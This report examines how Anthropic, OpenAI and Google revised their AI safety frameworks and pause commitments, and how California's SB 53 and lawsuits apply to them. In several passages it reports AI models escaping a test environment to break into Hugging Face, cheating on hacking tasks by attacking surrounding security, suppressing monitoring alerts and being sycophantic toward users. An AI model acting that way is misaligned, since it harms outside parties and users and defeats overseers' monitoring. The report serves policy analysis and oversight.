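Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even when the policy does not require a pause. This is a statement of intent, which a company could honour by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against it.

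The revisions also changed the definition of "highly capable", on which both remaining promises to delay depend. Under version 3.4, a model can qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make a year's progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, the doubled pace would be roughly 81-fold. The company added that this second test would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down by as much. AI could therefore be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before this test was met.

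### How did OpenAI and Google change theirs?

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with two levels of capability. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough at that level. It therefore kept a pause commitment and stated more directly when it would apply.

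The same revision added a competitor clause. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's had been, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

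*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's comparison of the two versions, finds the second more sensibly structured and better at addressing the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Google's promise has been conditional for longer. METR counted Google DeepMind among the six companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, but in its February 2025 framework Google wrote only that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting work on hold. It also wrote that it might adopt some of its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. Google has therefore had less to withdraw than Anthropic, and the allowances for rivals in its current framework continue its earlier approach.

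### Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise?

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. The danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that pauses alone may not reduce it. If the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful of them will set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. On this argument, keeping the promise could make the world less safe.

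This argument has some force, but it doesn't fully explain the change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could already lower its requirements if a careless rival reached a threshold first or was about to. The old policy would have bound Anthropic most tightly if it reached a threshold first, with no rival close. Version 3.0 still requires a delay if Anthropic is well ahead, but not if its lead is small. Any leading company could make the same argument, and if they all did, nobody would stop. Anthropic answers that governments or other outside bodies should hold all developers to the same standard.

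Anthropic also gave three reasons that relate to its experience with the policy:

- Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial did not show clearly that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and says it weakened the case for persuading others to act.
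- Politicians had become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness than in safety, particularly at the federal level.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour, because a company that kept an impressive promise but quietly made it meaningless would have attracted less criticism.

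When Anthropic published the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky, who led it, wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He acknowledged that Anthropic had let people believe it had irrevocably bound itself to pause, although the policy had always been open to revision. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

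Critics, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, considered this a broken promise. They had good reason, since Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment and some people had trusted the company because of it. In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it made the change openly and explained it. It also withdrew the promise before it had to choose, for any model, between pausing and breaking its word. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw shortly before it becomes difficult to keep.

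Williams and Freund credit frameworks like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. They also see value in the new reporting, but they find gaps in outside review and in the risks covered.

#### Did legal exposure play a part?

No source shows that liability was the motive for any of these changes. Anthropic mentions its compliance framework only in passing in its announcement, as evidence that its ideas had influenced lawmakers. But companies rarely admit to weakening a promise for legal reasons, so the dates and pattern of the changes are better evidence than their explanations.

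| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic publishes version 2.0, with a competitor clause |
| February 2025 | Google makes some protocols depend on other developers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause |
| September 2025 | The governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework |
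| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its general pause commitment |

The companies added all three competitor clauses before SB 53 was signed, so they were not responding to the law as passed. They may still have been worried about regulation more generally. The EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and was drafting the Code of Practice when Google and OpenAI made their changes. Anthropic's version 2.0 appeared about two weeks after the veto of SB 1047. This timing is weak evidence that the company relaxed because a stricter law had failed. Anthropic must have been working on such a long document well before the veto, and the theory would not explain why the same version added new thresholds and reports.

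Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause commitment fits the liability theory poorly. By then the company had put its legal obligations in a separate document, so removing the promise from the voluntary policy gave it little extra protection. It may have given some, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers claims about voluntary policies. Karnofsky also began pushing for the change around early 2025, if his account is accurate, months before California passed the law.

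Anthropic added several precise promises that were easy to keep, such as to produce a Risk Report every three to six months and to discuss a significant new internal model within 30 days. If fear of lawsuits had driven the changes, we would expect it to have softened such promises instead. It also kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found it could provide at reasonable cost, but removed the promise that might one day have required it to stop.

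This pattern fits commercial pressure better, and so does the timing. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". The company was therefore approaching thresholds that required safeguards it doubted it could provide alone. Competition and technical difficulty are hard to separate, since a safeguard that takes two years to build is a much bigger problem for a company if its rivals won't wait.

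Liability may still have influenced where Anthropic put its promises. The pause commitment was outside the legal framework, so Anthropic could withdraw it without having to satisfy SB 53, which probably made the change easier. This does not show that Anthropic separated the documents for that purpose. Publishing the justification that SB 53 requires would have been little trouble, since Anthropic published one anyway.

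### OpenAI's Astra pause

The first major test of a pause commitment came at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before.

A model is at that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It is also at that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had treated its earlier models as High at most.

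Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slowdown as required by the framework.

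#### What did OpenAI stop, and for how long?

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work, some because of the threshold and some after a separate incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI gave these details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026).

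| Work that OpenAI stopped | Main reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored limited code execution "fairly quickly", then reviewed each type of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Possible Critical capability | From 7 August; a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
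| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | New safety and security requirements | Still on hold on 1 September |

The most attention went to OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. But OpenAI attributes that pause to the Hugging Face incident, so it is weaker evidence that the company obeyed its framework than the headlines suggested. The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI linked them directly to the Critical threshold.

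The pauses were also partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluation under stricter controls, and let Astra work continue where it already met the new standard. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads the promise to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. A strict reading could require all development of Astra to have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it specified stricter controls the same day and stopped whatever fell short of them. The second reading is plausible, but it lets a company end a pause almost immediately by writing the new standard itself.

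OpenAI said the measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI published no figure for the total cost, so outsiders cannot compare it with what the company would have earned from an earlier release.

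#### The release

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. In one expert test, the model broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a web page, and then ran commands on the computer. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, which is why OpenAI also relied on separate classifiers, monitoring and limits on access. To test for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without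 its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This was 27 days after it first announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. The company limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

OpenAI decided when the threshold applied, what safeguards were necessary and whether they worked, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. It said it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations to test Astra, but it kept the final decision. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, the staff responsible for these judgments, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

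Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that a pause commitment can affect a company's conduct. OpenAI stopped valuable work and didn't invoke its competitor clause, even though Anthropic considered a similar pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The promise to halt development was also voluntary, since OpenAI had left it out of its legal text.

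Legal pressure could still have played a part. The EU's AI Office had gained its enforcement powers five days before the announcement, and the Code of Practice covers the risk of cyberattacks. In its three posts about the pause, OpenAI mentions no legal duty. It attributes the pause to Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident, which had just shown how much damage a model could do during testing. We cannot tell whether OpenAI would have been as strict without that incident.

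#### Has OpenAI rewritten its framework?

OpenAI began revising the Preparedness Framework during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, and to suit more capable models.

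Rewriting the framework now could weaken or strengthen OpenAI's commitments. A company that has just found a promise burdensome has a reason to weaken it. But OpenAI released Astra under the existing framework instead of changing the rules first, and its later statements suggest it may adopt stricter commitments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star", and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

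OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, explains its safeguards from training to release but does not appear to replace the framework. Until the new version is published, it is unclear whether it will still include the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

### Anthropic's delay without a promise

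Anthropic announced a pause three months after saying that its safeguards made one unnecessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's measures as voluntary actions in support of principles that Amodei wants legislators to adopt. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these principles include outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

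Anthropic's delay lasts six weeks, and the company may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay applies to the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It does not by itself stop Anthropic from training those models or using them internally.

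The commercial cost of pausing is unclear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, amid growing criticism from the AI safety community. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign of a powerful model or of good management, so a pause may sometimes cost a company less than the collective action argument assumes. A six-week delay is also much easier to bear than the open-ended one Anthropic promised in 2023.

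Anthropic's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a general promise to do so. But outsiders have less to check its conduct against than they had with Astra. OpenAI had published a description of the Critical level years before having to apply it, so critics could compare its conduct with that description. Anthropic, by contrast, will itself decide in January what counts as satisfactory progress.

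## Has anyone enforced a company's own safety framework against it?

As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 made AI companies' safety frameworks enforceable in California, no regulator or court appears to have found that a company broke its own framework. In February and again in September, The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of violating the act. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, but the suit concerns a hacking incident and appears to rely on broader laws.

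The Midas Project made both accusations by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company had published about its models. Whether the accusations succeed depends heavily on a few phrases.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

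OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards that each capability level requires. For High cyber capability, these include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". They are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own, for instance by deceiving its developer. Nolan reported that the Midas Project argued OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards and had therefore broken both its framework and the law.

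OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability.

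The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, but in the next column, where OpenAI explains the risk. That makes its account of what it meant believable. The column of requirements contains no such condition, however, and two other parts of the framework favour the Midas Project's reading:

- A separate table already deals with long-range autonomy. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add almost nothing.
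- "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the arguments that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy in its safeguards report, rather than use it as a reason not to write one.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to two overlapping abilities. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate a whole cyberattack. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy to include carrying out a cyberattack unaided, yet it treated the model as lacking this autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

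GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took to suggest improved "long-horizon autonomy", but it solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of the model's internal use, which happened only after the fact, would not be adequate for a safeguards report. If the clause did apply, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it had not met its requirements.

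The Midas Project has the better case on the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so OpenAI's sincerity would not be a complete defence. A court could still accept the narrower reading if it found the clause ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and an unclear penal law in favour of the accused. A safety framework under SB 53 has something in common with both, and no court has decided which approach applies.

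OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act lets companies choose their own rules and change them. The Frontier Governance Framework, which has been OpenAI's legal framework since May, has no equivalent clause, so the state would probably struggle to enforce this promise for later models.

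### The missing risk tiers

The September accusation concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which uses tiers numbered one to three to describe a model's risk. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the major models OpenAI had released since May. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework.

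This accusation is weaker than the first because OpenAI never quite promised to publish risk tiers. It wrote, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which lets the company decide when to use them. It had set none for harmful manipulation.

Two other passages are firmer. OpenAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and that it will "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". But it could satisfy the first commitment by reviewing the tiers privately, and the second by publishing its results without tier numbers.

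The missing number hardly matters for some risks, because readers can work out the tier themselves. OpenAI defines Tier 3 for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and it publicly rated Astra as Critical. Readers can't work out the tier for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

Another reason the accusation is stronger on loss of control is that SB 53 requires each model report to summarise risk assessments, including those for loss of control, and hedges in a framework can't remove a statutory requirement. OpenAI could answer that it published relevant results under other headings, such as the tests in which Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems. The dispute would then be about how complete a summary must be.

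Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally. If it did, it probably followed its framework. If it didn't, it would have to argue that the tiers were inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row, the first only weeks after it published the framework. The Attorney General can demand the records that would settle this, but the Midas Project cannot. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

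A numerical threshold leaves less room for this kind of argument, though a company can still dispute what the threshold covers. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have penalised xAI for breaking its framework. If xAI had released the model in 2026, the case against it would have been much simpler than either accusation against OpenAI.

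### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The breach lasted several days. OpenAI established that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the breach and told the FBI, according to a letter from 15 state attorneys general published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026).

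The breach did not trigger SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents, according to Politico's reporting as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The reason is how the act defines such incidents.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the breach compares |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
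| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last category is the closest fit. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not trying to provoke them into deceiving it, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not just that they escaped unobserved.

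The public probably learned more from OpenAI's announcement than it would have from a compulsory report, since California keeps those reports confidential. When the law does not require outside disclosure, OpenAI's framework commits the company only to considering whether it is "advisable". OpenAI therefore went beyond both the act and its own promises by disclosing the breach, although Hugging Face already knew about it and might have made it public anyway. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that also did not trigger the act.

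#### Why did OpenAI ask for a stronger law?

A month later, on 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that companies are still training or testing. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the act, which it had lobbied against in 2025.

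OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. It also had a commercial reason, since by August it was already paying for extensive monitoring and delaying some of its research, and a legal requirement would place similar burdens on its rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Fortune that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that start-ups often cannot absorb compliance costs.

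How much the change would hurt start-ups depends on which companies have to comply. If California applied the new duties only to large developers, as it does with its framework requirements, companies with revenue of $500 million or less would be exempt. The costs would then fall mainly on OpenAI's largest competitors, several of which had just disclosed incidents of their own.

OpenAI also defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but it would leave out a model that sabotaged OpenAI's own research or disabled its monitoring without affecting anyone else. The request was a real change of position, but it would mostly add duties that OpenAI had already begun to carry out.

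### What have regulators done?

In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have acted publicly on either of the Midas Project's accusations since then, though it could be investigating privately.

The Hugging Face breach brought a much faster response. On 3 August the 15 attorneys general, from states including Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop testing models' advanced hacking abilities until it could do so safely. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. None accused it of breaking its safety framework, and those laws do not specifically require a company to follow its own framework.

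California, which was not among the 15, opened its own investigation in September (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). At the end of that month, the California Department of Justice announced a formal demand for information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

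On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta calls this a public nuisance, meaning an unlawful danger to the community, and calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

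Boone does not mention SB 53, so it is unclear whether the state is also relying on it. The claim about deceptive promises overlaps with the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Bonta had practical reasons to use other laws. OpenAI's legal framework covers models that it has "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", which may not include a model in a hacking test. The act's fines are also modest, whereas in this lawsuit Bonta is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

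Some of the evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that AI agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also became public partly because OpenAI had explained its reading of the clause in a system card. This gives companies a reason to publish less, as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts some will when penalties rise. The state can reply that describing a danger honestly should not free OpenAI from responsibility for it.

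The EU's AI Office does not appear to have publicly penalised any company over its safety framework since gaining the power to do so in August. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies relies on consumer protection law.

### Can employees enforce a framework?

OpenAI's employees can see much of what the Midas Project could not, including whether the company assigned risk tiers. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI invites any employee to report a suspected violation and promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

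In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

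The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator an accurate picture, and a company could enforce the rule sincerely and still frighten other staff. Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what information the three shared, what the rules allowed, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way.

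SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is right. The act may well cover safety researchers, but it does not protect reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR. They would have a stronger case if they had also raised a concern inside OpenAI that met the act's conditions, and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

Two months before the dismissals, the 15 attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI not punish any employee for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. They based part of their case on press interviews with anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. SB 53 does not protect that kind of disclosure either.

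## What do courts and consumer regulators make of safety promises?

Most legal action over AI companies' safety promises has relied on laws much older than SB 53. Families, a former donor and several states have sued over deception, defective products and misuse of charitable money, and the FTC has opened an inquiry. In the main cases, no court appears to have decided whether a company misled anyone about safety. Judges have ruled on which claims can proceed, which court should hear them and whether the plaintiff sued in time.

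| Case | Claim closest to a broken promise | Main ruling so far | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Deceptive trade practices | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | The judge was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech |
| Raine v. OpenAI and related cases | Unfair competition | One judge will manage the California cases together (February 2026) | Procedure |
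| Musk v. OpenAI | Breach of charitable trust | Dismissed (May 2026) | Time limit |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Deception and fraud | Returned to state court (September 2026) | Jurisdiction |

### When is a safety promise deceptive?

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a test that the FTC has used since 1983, a practice is deceptive if:

1. the company made a statement, left something out or otherwise conveyed a message;
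2. the message was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the message was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. State laws are similar. Florida's test, quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, is also whether a reasonable consumer was likely to be misled, but it includes the words "to the consumer's detriment". Fraud is harder to prove because the plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew its statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and that people relied on it.

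Courts distinguish claims of fact from puffery. Suppose a company advertises, "We put safety first, and we never release a model until outside experts have tested it for biological weapons risks." The claim about putting safety first is probably puffery, because no evidence could show exactly when a company stops doing so. The claim about testing is a claim of fact, and a single release without that testing would make it false. If the company had written only that it "works with outside experts to make models safe", the claim would be true as long as it had consulted a few.

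Under deception law, a company that meant a promise when it made it and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. But if it stops using outside testers and leaves the sentence about them on its website, it is misdescribing what it does now. Deception law is therefore easier to use against outdated promises than withdrawn ones, and it would be hard to use against Anthropic for openly withdrawing its pause commitment.

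Materiality may be the harder condition for safety frameworks to meet. A parent choosing a chatbot may well care whether it is safe for teenagers, but a promise about securing model weights less clearly affects anyone's decision to subscribe. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company could try to rebut that presumption by arguing that it wrote its framework for governments and researchers.

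### How else can a promise be used in court?

A safety statement can also be evidence for claims that do not depend on deception. Florida's complaint uses OpenAI's statements and past decisions in two such ways.

- **To show knowledge.** In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The Florida Attorney General cites this as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead.
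- **To show that a safer product was possible.** Florida argues that OpenAI could have reduced the harm by listening to its own scientists and by not dissolving its safety research teams. A company that never had such a team would not face this argument.

A promise may also help create a legal duty. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from one of the newer suits, includes a claim for "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, particularly if people relied on the protection. A public safety promise could help show that a company took on that job. Using a promise to help establish a duty goes further than the Wal-Mart case, in which the company's manual served only as evidence.

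### The suits over users' deaths

After her 14-year-old son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, along with the company's founders and Google. Her lawyers, quoted in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, said the case was about "marketing a defective product". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, and she let the product claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A ruling at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the company had deceived anyone. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial will decide that question.

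Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines brought product liability and negligence claims, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Their *First Amended Complaint* also includes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

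OpenAI's published policies matter in this case mainly as evidence. The family's lawyer said that OpenAI had twice changed its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm (Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). The Raines also say that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to automatically refuse some other requests, such as those that would violate copyright. If they can prove both points, they could argue that OpenAI knew how to build a stricter safeguard and chose a weaker one.

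OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis help more than 100 times, and it cited misuse of the product and pre-existing risk factors. It also relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

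More suits followed, and on 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the California cases to proceed together, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group includes twelve cases, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design", its tendency to agree with users. Later complaints make much the same claims. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, combines four product and negligence claims with unfair competition, wrongful death and a claim on behalf of the person who died.

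OpenAI is also defending three suits in a Florida federal court over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

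Many of these defences would be less useful against a claim about a broken promise. Florida's deception law covers services as well as goods, so it does not matter whether ChatGPT is a product. Section 230 concerns other people's content, not a company's own advertising. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A state or the FTC also does not have to prove that a particular statement led to a particular death. Families, however, would have to show what they or their relative had read and believed, which would be difficult because a teenager in distress is unlikely to have read a safety policy.

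### Florida's suit against OpenAI

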